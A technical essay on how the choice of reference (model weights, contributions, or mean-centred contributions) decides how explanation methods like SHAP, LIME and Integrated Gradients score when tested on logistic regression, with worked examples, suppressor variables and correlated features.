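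An example from Enouen and Liu shows how much a SHAP score and a slope can differ. The model is cos(2πx_1) + sin(2πx_2), with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x_1 = 1/4 the cosine is zero, which is also its average, so SHAP gives x_1 a score of zero. Enouen and Liu use this to warn against concluding that the model ignores x_1. The score is correct, even though the cosine curve is at its steepest there, with a slope of −2π (about −6.3), and a small change in x_1 would have its largest effect.

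The same thing happens in a logistic regression whenever a feature is at its average. If an instance of the example model has x_1 at its average of 0.5, the features are independent, and SHAP explains the log odds, then the correct SHAP value for x_1 is zero. x_1 therefore can't rank above any feature with a nonzero score. The weights rank x_1 first, and the test counts the difference as an error by SHAP.

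Enouen and Liu suggest using the gradient of the SHAP values to measure local sensitivity. This gradient is the rate at which a feature's SHAP value changes as the feature changes. For a logistic regression, this gives a fairer way to use the weights. Under the same assumptions, the SHAP value of x_1 is −0.8 for A and 0.8 for B. From A to B, it rises by 1.6 while x_1 rises by 0.8, so the rate is 2, which is the weight of x_1.

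A researcher could therefore check SHAP against w by looking at how its scores change between instances, without expecting any single explanation to equal w. This would also catch shuffled explanations, because swapping the SHAP values of A and B would change the calculated rate for x_1 from 2 to −2.

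## Choosing a reference that depends on the instance

Grading answers to the contribution question requires reference scores that change with the instance. In a logistic regression, the log odds are the intercept plus a term w_j x_j for each feature j, which is the amount that feature adds to the log odds of the instance. The list of all d terms can therefore serve as the reference, called the contribution reference. In the example model, it is (0.2, −0.6, 0.45) for instance A and (1.8, −0.2, 0.1) for instance B.

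The probability doesn't split up like this, because a term's effect on it depends on all the other terms.

### Contributions as ground truth

In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) proposed these terms, which they called additive log odds ratio scores, as ground truth a year before OpenXAI used the weights. The first author, Akhavan Rahnama, later criticised the weights as a global reference. In 2023 the group renamed the terms model-intrinsic additive scores (MIAS) and extended the approach to linear regression, whose output is already a sum.

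The test computes w_j x_j for each feature of an instance, runs an explanation method on that instance, and takes the rank correlation between the two lists. The method has to explain the log odds, not the probability. The test compares absolute values, so an explanation with every sign wrong can still get a perfect score.

Their smallest example is a logistic regression for the logical function AND, which returns 1 only if both inputs are 1. Both weights are 0.422. For the input (1, 0), the contributions are 0.422 × 1 = 0.422 and 0.422 × 0 = 0. Rahnama and colleagues conclude that the two features are equally important globally, but that only the first contributes to this prediction. (With the intercept they print, 0.69, the model would predict 1 for all four possible inputs, so it can't be computing AND. The intercept doesn't affect the two contributions.)

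The score of zero seems odd, since AND returns 0 for this input precisely because the second feature is 0. The feature scores zero only because the data encode "false" as 0. If they used −1 instead, a model with weights of 0.211 and an intercept 0.422 higher would make exactly the same predictions. The contributions for the same input would then be 0.211 and −0.211, so the second feature would matter as much as the first.

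Rahnama and colleagues treat naive Bayes in the same way. This classifier assumes that the features are independent within each class, so its log odds are a sum too. Each feature's term is the logarithm of the ratio between how common the feature's value is in one class and how common it is in the other. Their example has two features and three rows of data per class, which gives log odds of −6x_1 − 12x_2 for class 0. For the instance (−2, −1), each feature contributes about 12, because the slope for x_2 is twice as steep but x_1 is twice as far from zero.

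The decomposition predates Rahnama and colleagues, whose contribution was to use such terms to grade other explanations. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, mention that taking the logarithm of the naive Bayes equation gives a contribution for each feature value, and cite work on this from 1997. They show the result for a woman on the Titanic whose predicted chance of survival is 67%, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Being female accounts for the whole increase, while travelling third class and being an adult both lower it.

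### Measuring from a comparison point

Rahnama and colleagues anticipate the objection that infinitely many lists of numbers add up to the same log odds. They reply that theirs is "the *only* decomposition that the model uses". This is true of the arithmetic that a computer performs on the numbers it receives, but those numbers depend on how somebody coded the data, as the AND example shows. For any comparison point r, the same log odds also equal

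z = (b + w_1 r_1 + … + w_d r_d) + w_1 (x_1 − r_1) + … + w_d (x_d − r_d)

The first bracketed expression is the log odds at r. Each remaining term is what feature j adds by being x_j instead of r_j, and these terms form the centred contribution reference. Setting r to all zeros gives w_j x_j again, so the uncentred reference also has a comparison point, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

A common choice for r is the mean of each feature. The centred contributions then equal the SHAP values of the log odds, if SHAP treats the features as independent. SHAP starts from the average output, which for the log odds is b + w_1 r_1 + … + w_d r_d, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. When x_j becomes known, w_j r_j changes to w_j x_j and the other terms stay the same. This change is w_j (x_j − r_j) no matter which features are already known, so averaging it over all feature orders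 gives the same value.

In the example model every mean is 0.5, so the average log odds are −1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. A's centred contributions are

2(0.1 − 0.5) = −0.8

−1(0.6 − 0.5) = −0.1

0.5(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2

Adding them to −0.25 gives A's log odds, −0.95. Lundberg and Lee state the formula for linear models under the name Linear SHAP, but they print the starting value as b, which is correct only if the weighted means add up to zero. Here b is −1, so their version would give −1 − 0.7 = −1.7 instead of −0.95.

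The formula doesn't hold for the probability. With the means as the comparison point, learning x_1 lowers A's probability by 0.179 if it comes first and by 0.184 if it comes last. Because the order matters, SHAP has to average over orders, and the result is no longer a weight times a distance.

The independence assumption also matters. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) lists Linear SHAP among the algorithms that use interventional SHAP, which fills in unknown features with values drawn independently of the known ones. Conditional SHAP instead draws those values from their distribution given the known features.

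*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) gives an example with two features that are always equal to each other and are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model's log odds are 2x_1, so x_2 has a weight of zero. When both features are 1, interventional SHAP gives x_1 a score of 1 and x_2 a score of 0. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.5, because x_2 predicts the output as well as x_1 does. Enouen and Liu prefer conditional SHAP because they think interventional SHAP overemphasises the algebra of the model at the expense of the statistics of the data. But a reference read from the model's weights describes the algebra, so a fair test against it has to use interventional SHAP.

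### Situational importance

Lundberg and Lee credit the linear formula to later work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who set r_j to the mean and call w_j (x_j − r_j) the "situational importance" of a feature's value. This is the difference between what the feature contributes at that value and what it contributes on average. Štrumbelj and Kononenko cite *Interpreting and Using Regression*, a 1982 book by the political scientist Christopher Achen.

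Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, credits the same book with advocating "level importance", which is a feature's coefficient times its mean. The two quantities add up to the uncentred contribution:

w_j x_j = w_j r_j + w_j (x_j − r_j)

Level importance, w_j r_j, is the same for every instance, while situational importance varies. For x_1 in instance A, their sum, w_1 x_1, is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The feature adds 1 to the log odds on average, but it adds only 0.2 in A because its value there is so low. So although w_j x_j varies between instances, it includes a constant that does not depend on the instance.

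### Three rankings of the same features

The three references rank A's features in three different orders:

| Reference | Scores for A | Ranking for A | Scores for B | Ranking for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (2, −1, 0.5) | x_1, x_2, x_3 | (2, −1, 0.5) | x_1, x_2, x_3 |
| Contributions | (0.2, −0.6, 0.45) | x_2, x_3, x_1 | (1.8, −0.2, 0.1) | x_1, x_2, x_3 |
| Contributions centred on the means | (−0.8, −0.1, 0.2) | x_1, x_3, x_2 | (0.8, 0.3, −0.15) | x_1, x_2, x_3 |

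For A, centring reverses the order of the contributions, so an explanation that matches one version perfectly has a rank correlation of −1 with the other. Most of the difference comes from x_1. Its value of 0.1 is close to zero, so it contributes little when the reference is zero. But 0.1 is far below the mean, which is the main reason A's log odds are lower than average.

All three rankings agree for B, so a rank correlation could not distinguish the references, but the signs differ. The weight of x_2 is negative, so B's value of 0.2 lowers the log odds compared with a value of zero. Because 0.2 is below the mean, it lowers them less than the mean value would, and the centred contribution is positive. The sign of x_3's contribution changes for a similar reason. An explanation that matches B's uncentred contributions would have a sign agreement of only 1/3 with the centred ones at K = 3.

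How much the choice of reference matters therefore depends on the test set. If most instances resembled B, the average rank correlation would hardly change, but if many resembled A, it could change from very good to very bad.

### Changing units and zero points

A good reference should not depend on arbitrary details of how somebody recorded the data. Suppose a model uses temperature, and the weight is 0.18 per degree Celsius. A model that uses Fahrenheit can make the same predictions with a weight of 0.1 and a different intercept. On a day of 20°C, or 68°F, when the average is 15°C, or 59°F, the scores for temperature are:

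| Reference | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| Contribution | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| Contribution centred on the mean | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes both the size of a degree and the position of zero. The next table shows these two kinds of change separately for instance A. In the second row, the unit for x_3 is ten times as large, so its value falls from 0.9 to 0.09 and its weight rises from 0.5 to 5. In the third row, x_1 is measured from 1 instead of 0, so its value is −0.9 and the intercept is 1 instead of −1. A's log odds are −0.95 in every row.

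| Version of the data | Weights | Contributions | Contributions centred on the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, −1, 0.5) | (0.2, −0.6, 0.45) | (−0.8, −0.1, 0.2) |
| Larger unit for x_3 | (2, −1, 5) | (0.2, −0.6, 0.45) | (−0.8, −0.1, 0.2) |
| New zero point for x_1 | (2, −1, 0.5) | (−1.8, −0.6, 0.45) | (−0.8, −0.1, 0.2) |

The larger unit moves x_3 from last to first in the ranking by weight, and the new zero point does the same for x_1 in the ranking by contribution. Neither change affects the mean-centred contributions, because the mean shifts and rescales with the data.

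Changing a feature's unit doesn't change its contribution w_j x_j, but adding a constant a to the feature adds w_j a to the contribution without changing the weight. These rules are exact for a model rewritten to make the same predictions. A model retrained on the new data may differ slightly if training penalises large weights, because the penalty depends on the units.

Even after centring, the contributions of a categorical feature's individual columns can depend on an arbitrary choice of weights. Suppose housing has three columns, for renting, owning and living rent-free, and exactly one of them is 1 in each row. Adding 1 to all three weights and subtracting 1 from the intercept leaves every prediction unchanged. If each category holds a third of the people, the centred contributions for someone who rents change by 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. These changes add up to zero, so the total for housing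 stays the same, and a researcher should compare totals rather than the contributions of individual columns.

### Evidence from rescaled data

Rahnama and colleagues ran their test on 20 datasets and scaled the numerical features in three ways. Each way puts zero, and therefore the comparison point of w_j x_j, in a different place. The average rank correlations for logistic regression were:

| Scaling | Position of zero | LIME | SHAP |
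|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | mean | 0.497 | 0.396 |
| Min-max | lowest value | 0.150 | 0.397 |
| Robust | median | 0.315 | 0.618 |

LIME beat SHAP with standard scaling and lost to it with the other two scaling methods, although scaling never changed a model's accuracy by more than 3.5 percentage points. Scaling mattered much less with naive Bayes, where SHAP's average stayed between 0.40 and 0.42 and LIME's between 0.55 and 0.65.

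Rahnama and colleagues don't explain why scaling has a large effect for only one of the models, but the reason may be how the references are defined. A naive Bayes term compares how common a value is in each class. This ratio doesn't depend on the units or the zero point, so the reference stays the same after scaling. The logistic regression reference changes whenever the zero point moves.

SHAP should agree best with w_j x_j when zero is the point from which SHAP measures. The results for five datasets that have two classes and only numerical features are revealing:

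| Dataset | SHAP, standard scaling | SHAP, robust scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 0.898 | 0.924 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.833 | 0.977 |
| Haberman | 0.377 | 0.961 |
| Pima Indians | 0.856 | 0.985 |
| Spambase | 0.244 | 0.967 |

SHAP's scores are close to 1 when zero is the median, so the researchers had probably set SHAP to measure from the medians. If it had measured from the means, its scores should instead have been close to 1 with standard scaling, because centring changes nothing when the means are already zero. If SHAP did measure from the medians, its score of 0.244 on Spambase is mostly the result of a mismatch between two comparison points, and not a sign that it explained the model badly.

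### Choosing the comparison point

Centring on the mean removes the dependence on units and zero points, but using the mean is still a choice. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change an attribution. The mean also depends on which group is averaged. A bank explaining why it refused a loan could compare the applicant with the average applicant or with the average successful one.

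Instance A shows how much can depend on this. Using B as the comparison point gives a third ranking:

| Comparison point | Log odds there | Contributions for A | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | −1 | (0.2, −0.6, 0.45) | x_2, x_3, x_1 |
| Feature means | −0.25 | (−0.8, −0.1, 0.2) | x_1, x_3, x_2 |
| Instance B | 0.7 | (−1.6, −0.4, 0.35) | x_1, x_2, x_3 |

All three rows are correct, but they explain different gaps between A's log odds and those at the comparison point: 0.05, −0.7 and −1.65.

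A researcher could put any feature with a nonzero weight at the top of the ranking by choosing an r that differs from the instance only in that feature, because all the other contributions would then be zero. Nobody is likely to choose such an r in good faith, but the possibility is a reason to fix r before seeing any scores.

The 2023 MIAS paper criticised tests that replace features with their averages, partly because a feature already at its average appears to have no importance. Under the paper's own reference, a feature at zero also appears to have no importance, and zero is the average under standard scaling. This is reasonable for a contribution, since a feature that doesn't differ from the comparison point can't explain why the output differs.

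Mathematical principles don't determine the choice either. Taimeskhanov and Garreau build attributions for complicated functions from attributions for simple functions that equal 1 on part of a feature's range and 0 elsewhere. A linear model's attribution is then w_j under one choice of attributions for the simple functions and w_j x_j under another.

Enouen and Liu distinguish between replacing a missing feature with a fixed value and averaging the output over many values of that feature. These can give different results in a nonlinear model. For the log odds of a logistic regression, they give the same contributions if the fixed value is the feature's mean, because averaging w_j x_j over the data gives w_j times the mean of x_j. This is true even if no real instance could have that value, such as 0.4 for a column that contains only zeros and ones.

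### Matching the reference to the question

For most methods the right reference is already clear, but LIME's coefficients can be either slopes or contributions.

Some versions of LIME switch features on and off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the scores then depend on how much weight LIME gives each altered version of the instance, and that one weighting produces the SHAP values. In the log odds of a logistic regression, however, switching feature j from r_j to x_j always adds w_j (x_j − r_j). Every weighting that determines the coefficients therefore recovers the centred contributions, as long as LIME doesn't shrink its coefficients or leave features out.

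Other versions fit a line to the feature values themselves, so their coefficients are slopes. A researcher can compare these with w directly or convert them into contributions first. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) converts them by calculating how much the prediction of LIME's local model changes when each feature moves from its reference value to its actual value. For a linear local model, this is each coefficient times x_j − r_j. The results are directly comparable with SHAP values.

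The table shows which reference fits each question, and which methods return it exactly when they explain the log odds.

| Question about the instance | Reference | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| How much would the log odds change if this feature rose by one unit? | w_j | Gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME fitted to feature values |
| How much does this value add compared with zero? | w_j x_j | Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients from zero |
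| How much does it add compared with the average? | w_j (x_j − r_j), with r as the means | Interventional SHAP, Integrated Gradients from the means |
| How much does it add compared with some other instance or group? | w_j (x_j − r_j), with r as that instance or the group's means | SHAP or Integrated Gradients from the same r |

Zero is a sensible comparison point when it means "none", as with debt or the number of times a word appears, but it makes little sense for temperature or a calendar year. The mean suits questions about what makes an instance unusual, and a specific group suits questions about why one person got a different result from others. The weights and feature values don't determine which of these to use, so a reference that depends on the instance still requires choosing r.

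## When the weights mislead about importance

The weight reference and both contribution references are calculated from w, so problems with w affect all three. Two models can make the same predictions with different weights, and a feature with no relation to the label can have a large weight. Centring the contributions solves neither problem.

### Duplicated and correlated features

Suppose a dataset contains the same measurement twice, so that x_1 = x_2 in every row, and the log odds rise by 2 for each unit of that measurement. Any two weights that add up to 2 will produce this. For an instance where both features are 0.8 and their mean is 0.5, three of the possible models give:

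| Weights | Amount added to the log odds | Contributions | Contributions centred on the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1.6 | (1.6, 0) | (0.6, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 1.6 | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.3) |
| (0, 2) | 1.6 | (0, 1.6) | (0, 0.6) |

The weights (5, −3) would also work, and they would suggest that the second copy counts against the prediction.

The three models agree on every row of the data, but not on inputs where the two copies differ. At (1, 0), for example, they add 2, 1 and 0. Interventional SHAP and LIME evaluate the model at such inputs, and the gradient gives the slopes directly, so these methods can still recover the weights of whichever model they explain. Conditional SHAP can't, because it splits the credit evenly between the copies, as in the earlier example of two equal features. Each copy gets 0.3 in all three models, which matches only the second model.

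This also matters when features are only nearly identical. If x_1 and x_2 never differ by more than 0.05, replacing the weights (2, 0) with (1, 1) changes the log odds by at most 0.05 and the probability by at most about 0.01. A few training rows could then determine which feature ranks first. *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding* (Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues, 2017) lists high correlations between features as one reason the weights of linear classifiers trained on brain recordings are hard to interpret.

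### How training chooses between equal fits

Most software regularises the model by adding a penalty for large weights. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty to the sum of their absolute values. When several models fit equally well, even a very weak penalty can determine which one is selected.

For exact copies, the squares add up to 4 for (2, 0) and (0, 2) but only 2 for (1, 1), so L2 splits the weight evenly. The absolute values add up to 2 in all three cases, so L1 has no preference and the result depends on the software. A small difference between the features breaks the tie. If x_2 is always 0.9 times x_1, the options include:

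| Weights | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| (1.10, 0.99) | 2.10 | 2.21 |
| (0, 2.22) | 2.22 | 4.94 |

L1 now puts all the weight on x_1, while L2 still divides it almost equally.

With no penalty, the final weights of two exact copies of a feature depend on their starting values. Gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount, so the initial difference between them remains. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1 and have to add up to 2, they end at 1.2 and 0.8. A different random start could reverse their order.

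Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that the choice of penalty can change which features rank as important. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted one linear model with an L1 penalty and another with a mixture of L1 and L2, and ranked the genes by the average size of their interventional SHAP values. The mixed penalty recovered more of the 40 genes, because it spread the weight over groups of correlated genes instead of picking a few from each group.

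### Categories as columns

In the earlier housing example, a constant could move between the category weights and the intercept because one-hot coding gives each category its own column. A researcher can remove this ambiguity by omitting one category, which then has an implicit weight of zero, or can keep every column and let the penalty determine the weights.

Suppose that renting adds 0.9 more to the log odds than owning a home, and living rent-free adds 0.3 more than owning. All of these weights then give the same predictions:

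| Coding | Renting | Owning | Rent-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit renting | none | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Omit owning | 0.9 | none | 0.3 |
| Omit rent-free | 0.6 | −0.3 | none |
| Keep all, weak L2 penalty | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Keep all, weak L1 penalty | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0 |

A feature with a weight of 0.7 would outrank every housing column in the last three rows but not in the first two. The German Credit data have many category columns, so the choice of coding could change many such rankings. The gap between the highest and lowest category weights is 0.9 under every coding (counting an omitted category as zero), so it is a safer measure of how much housing can matter.

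### Suppressor variables

Even when the weights are unique, a large one doesn't show that a feature is related to the label. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two recording channels. The first picks up a brain signal plus interference, such as a heartbeat, and the second picks up only the interference. Four rows are enough to see the effect:

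| Label | Interference | x_1 (label + interference) | x_2 (interference) | x_1 − x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

A cut-off on x_1 alone classifies at most three rows correctly, and x_2 alone is no better than guessing. Subtracting x_2 from x_1 removes the interference and recovers every label. The best linear model therefore has weights proportional to (1, −1), which makes both features look equally important. Statisticians call x_2 a suppressor variable because it improves predictions without being related to the label.

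A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes have different averages on x_1 but the same average on x_2, the suppressor. The best linear classifier gives x_2 twice the weight of x_1 because the noise in the two features is correlated. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for x_1 and 0.04 for x_2. Rescaling the features could give x_1 the largest weight, but the weight of x_2 would still not be zero.

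Haufe and colleagues propose replacing each weight with the covariance between its feature and the model's output, and call the result an activation pattern. In the four-row example, the output x_1 − x_2 has a covariance of 1 with x_1 and 0 with x_2, so the pattern is (1, 0).

### Testing methods on data with suppressors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested explanation methods on logistic regressions without using the weights as ground truth. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. In these 8 × 8 pixel images, the class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. A correct explanation had to score the signal pixels above the others.

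They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other pixel. Guessing gives 0.5. At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfect and the activation patterns had AUROCs close to 1. LIME's averaged explanations levelled off at about 0.6, while a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations did moderately well. The model's own weights also highlighted the upper right corner, where there was no signal.

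Like w, this reference is the same for every image. The best methods for single images, which extend activation patterns to neural networks, produced maps that closely matched their averages over all images and barely resembled the image being explained. So basing the reference on the data instead of the model doesn't by itself make a test more local.

A later paper derives the results for a two-feature problem mathematically. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give both features noise with standard deviations s_1 and s_2 and correlation c, and put the class signal only in x_1. The best weights satisfy

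w_2 / w_1 = −c s_1 / s_2

The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated. In one illustration, with variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the two weights are almost equal in size. The gradient and LIME reproduce this pattern, and interventional SHAP gives each feature its weight times its value. Conditional SHAP also generally gives the suppressor a nonzero score, so accounting for correlations isn't enough to remove that score.

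The group later studied nonlinear models. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built three nonlinear image problems alongside a linear one and found that popular methods often did no better than random scores or a simple edge detector. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extended activation patterns to models that add up a curve for each feature. They applied the correction to COMPAS, one of the datasets in OpenXAI, to separate information about the label from suppression.

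It is less clear how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. Wilming, Budding and colleagues say the effect is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields.

### Explaining the model or the data

A natural reply is that an explanation of a model should describe what the model does. If x_2 rises by 1 and x_1 stays fixed, the output x_1 − x_2 falls by 1, so −1 is the correct weight for x_2. An explanation that scored x_2 at zero would omit a feature that can change the prediction.

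Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, question what it means to say a model "uses" such a feature. In the data, x_2 never changes alone. If the interference rises by 1, both features rise by 1 and the output stays the same. They give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need age to interpret a reading. A doctor who sees a large weight on age could then wrongly conclude that age affects the risk of the disease.

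One proposed criterion is that a feature should get a nonzero importance score only if it has a statistical association with the label. The argument for it is that common uses of explanations, such as checking a model against expert knowledge or making scientific discoveries, require this association. If a hiring model has a nonzero weight on sex, for instance, we can't tell from the weight alone whether the model uses sex to predict performance or to remove the influence of sex from another feature.

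Chen and colleagues argue that both kinds of explanation are legitimate and that the choice depends on the application. Other researchers disagree. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, one group recommends interventional SHAP for almost all uses, while another prefers conditional SHAP for risk management because interventional SHAP evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs.

Chen and colleagues recommend that explanations for a rejected loan applicant be "true to the model". They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a lending website. For each applicant, they replaced up to ten features with their averages, in order of their SHAP values. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when the order came from interventional SHAP than when it came from conditional SHAP.

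This result is almost guaranteed, because a feature's interventional SHAP value is exactly how much the log odds fall when the feature's mean replaces its actual value. The experiment shows that these values describe the model correctly, but not that an applicant who made the changes would be more likely to repay the loan.

For scientific discovery, "True to the Model or True to the Data?" recommends being "true to the data". In its gene experiment, conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes from the L1 model than interventional SHAP did, because it gave credit to correlated genes that the model did not use. In a model of five-year mortality, conditional SHAP also gave importance to body mass index, which was correlated with the model's inputs but was not one of them.

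The two views require different reference scores:

| Case | Explaining the model | Explaining the data |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies with weights (2, 0) | only the first copy matters | both copies are equally informative |
| Suppressor with weight −1 | it matters | it should score zero |
| Relevant feature left out of the model | it scores zero | it can have a nonzero score |
| Suitable reference | weights or contributions | known relationships between the features and the label |

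If the aim is to explain the data, comparing explanations with w can give a correct explanation a lower score. The activation pattern (1, 0) has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the weights (1, −1). The gradient scores 1, even though it gives the suppressor as much importance as the signal.

A reference based only on the data has the opposite weakness, because a method could score well by correlating each feature with the label without examining the model. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) avoid this problem in their correction for LIME and similar methods, presented in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. They relate the features to the local model's output instead of the true label, because using the label "would explain the task, not the model".

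Knowing the correlations may not be enough either. Martin and Haufe (2026) argue in *cc-Shapley* that even with two features, importance scores based only on observed data can show spurious associations, and that correcting them requires knowing what causes what.

The weights w are still a defensible reference for OpenXAI's purpose. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues note that the benchmark is mainly meant to help people understand a model's internal mechanics, not effects in the real world. A method that recovers a suppressor's weight passes that test, but its high score is not evidence that it finds the features related to disease or default.

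### Checks before relying on w

The first check for correlated features is to predict each feature from all the others and record R², the share of its variance that they explain. Correlations between pairs can miss a dependence that involves several features. With three equally common housing categories, for example, each pair of one-hot columns has a correlation of only −0.5, yet any two columns determine the third exactly. In linear regression, correlation with the other features multiplies the variance of a weight's estimate by 1/(1 − R²), which is 10 when R² is 0.9, and this formula is also a useful rough guide for logistic regression.

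A researcher can look for suppressors by comparing each feature's weight with its correlation with the label. A feature with a large weight and a correlation near zero may be a suppressor, but it may also be a real cause whose effect is offset by another feature.

The next check is to refit the model many times on resampled data. Each refit draws as many rows as the original training set, with replacement, and repeats the scaling and training. Suppose that x_1 and x_2 are nearly identical and three refits give:

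| Refit | w_1 | w_2 | w_3 | w_1 + w_2 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.1 | x_1, x_3, x_2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.0 | x_2, x_3, x_1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | x_1, x_2, x_3 |

The first two rankings are exact opposites, with a rank correlation of −1, although the combined weight of x_1 and x_2 hardly changes. A researcher could treat x_1 and x_2 as a single feature by adding their scores in both the reference and each explanation. For the top-K scores, recording how often each feature stays in the top K is also useful.

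Even if the ranking of weights changes between refits, comparing an explanation with the weights of the same model is still valid. But a single fitted model is a weak basis for ranking explanation methods, so the researcher should rerun the whole test on each refit and check whether the same method still scores best.

A stable ranking isn't sufficient either, because an L2 penalty will split the weight between two copies of a feature in every refit, and a suppressor will keep its large weight as long as the noise stays correlated. Some of the refits should therefore also change the penalty, the random starting weights and the coding of categories.

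## How the reference decides which explanation method wins

Two published tests use SHAP to explain a logistic regression on the same Pima diabetes data, and they report average rank correlations of −0.047 and 0.863. The lower score comes from OpenXAI, where Agarwal and colleagues compare SHAP's explanations with the model's weights. The higher score comes from *Can local additive explanations explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama and colleagues, 2023), which compares them with the contributions w_j x_j. The tests also differ in other ways, such as how they scale the data, but what SHAP calculates is enough to predict a large gap.

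### What each method returns

A logistic regression is simple enough that we can work out each method's answer without running the method. The table gives these answers for the log odds of the example model, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a mean of 0.5 for every feature.

| Method | What it returns | Instance A | Instance B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | w_j | (2, −1, 0.5) | (2, −1, 0.5) |
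| Integrated Gradients without multiplication by the input | w_j | (2, −1, 0.5) | (2, −1, 0.5) |
| LIME fitted to feature values | about w_j | about (2, −1, 0.5) | about (2, −1, 0.5) |
| Gradient times input | w_j x_j | (0.2, −0.6, 0.45) | (1.8, −0.2, 0.1) |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | w_j x_j | (0.2, −0.6, 0.45) | (1.8, −0.2, 0.1) |
| SHAP from the means | w_j (x_j − r_j) | (−0.8, −0.1, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.3, −0.15) |
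| LIME with its default bins | roughly w_j (x_j − r_j), with r as the means | (−1, −0.17, 0.25) | (1, 0.5, −0.25) |

Integrated Gradients appears twice because some software can skip its last step, the multiplication by x_j − r_j. The gradient of the log odds is w everywhere on the line from r to x, so its average is also w. Multiplying w_j by x_j − r_j gives the contribution of feature j. Without this step, the result is w and doesn't depend on r.

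The result is similar when the software explains the probability, because any average of the probability's gradients is still a positive multiple of w. On instance A, with r at zero, Integrated Gradients gives about (0.40, −0.20, 0.10) without the multiplication, which matches the order of the weights, and about (0.04, −0.12, 0.09) with it, which matches the order of the contributions.

SHAP's scores for the probability rank the features in nearly the same order as their contributions to the log odds, though the scores are not exact multiples of the contributions. Suppose r is a single point and feature 1 contributes more to the log odds than feature 2. Adding feature 1 to any set of known features then gives higher log odds than adding feature 2, and so a higher probability. SHAP averages over these sets, so feature 1 also gets the higher score. The order can change only if the ranking ignores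 signs, and then only between a positive and a negative score.

### LIME's default bins

LIME's software for tabular data doesn't normally fit a line to the feature values. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed what it does by default:

1. It divides each feature's range into four bins that hold equal numbers of training rows.
2. To make an altered version of the instance, it picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from that bin.
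3. It records a 1 for each feature whose value is in the same bin as the instance's value, and a 0 for the others.
4. It fits a linear model to these ones and zeros, giving more weight to versions that share more bins with the instance.

They prove that when LIME explains a linear function, the score of feature j approaches the following value as the number of samples grows:

w_j × (average value in the instance's bin − mean of the averages in the other bins)

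If a feature's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the four bin averages are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Instance A has x_1 = 0.1, which is in the lowest bin. The other three averages have a mean of 0.625, so LIME's score is 2 × (0.125 − 0.625) = −1, while the centred contribution is −0.8. In general, the score from four bins is 4/3 of the centred contribution the feature would have at its bin's average.

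Garreau and von Luxburg describe these scores as proportional to the model's coefficients and consider this desirable. Each feature's score is proportional to its coefficient, but the multiplier differs between features, so LIME can rank them differently from w. The rounding also makes the scores jump. If x_1 rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its centred contribution rises from −0.02 to 0.02, but LIME's score rises from −0.33 to 0.33.

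The number of bins also affects the scores. In one of Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments, a linear model had ten features and the instance was near the middle of each feature's range. Changing from four bins to five moved all ten scores close to zero, because the middle bin's average was about the same as the mean of the others. They object that this can erase meaningful features from the explanation. A score near zero is reasonable for a contribution measured from the average, but the score shouldn't depend on the number of bins.

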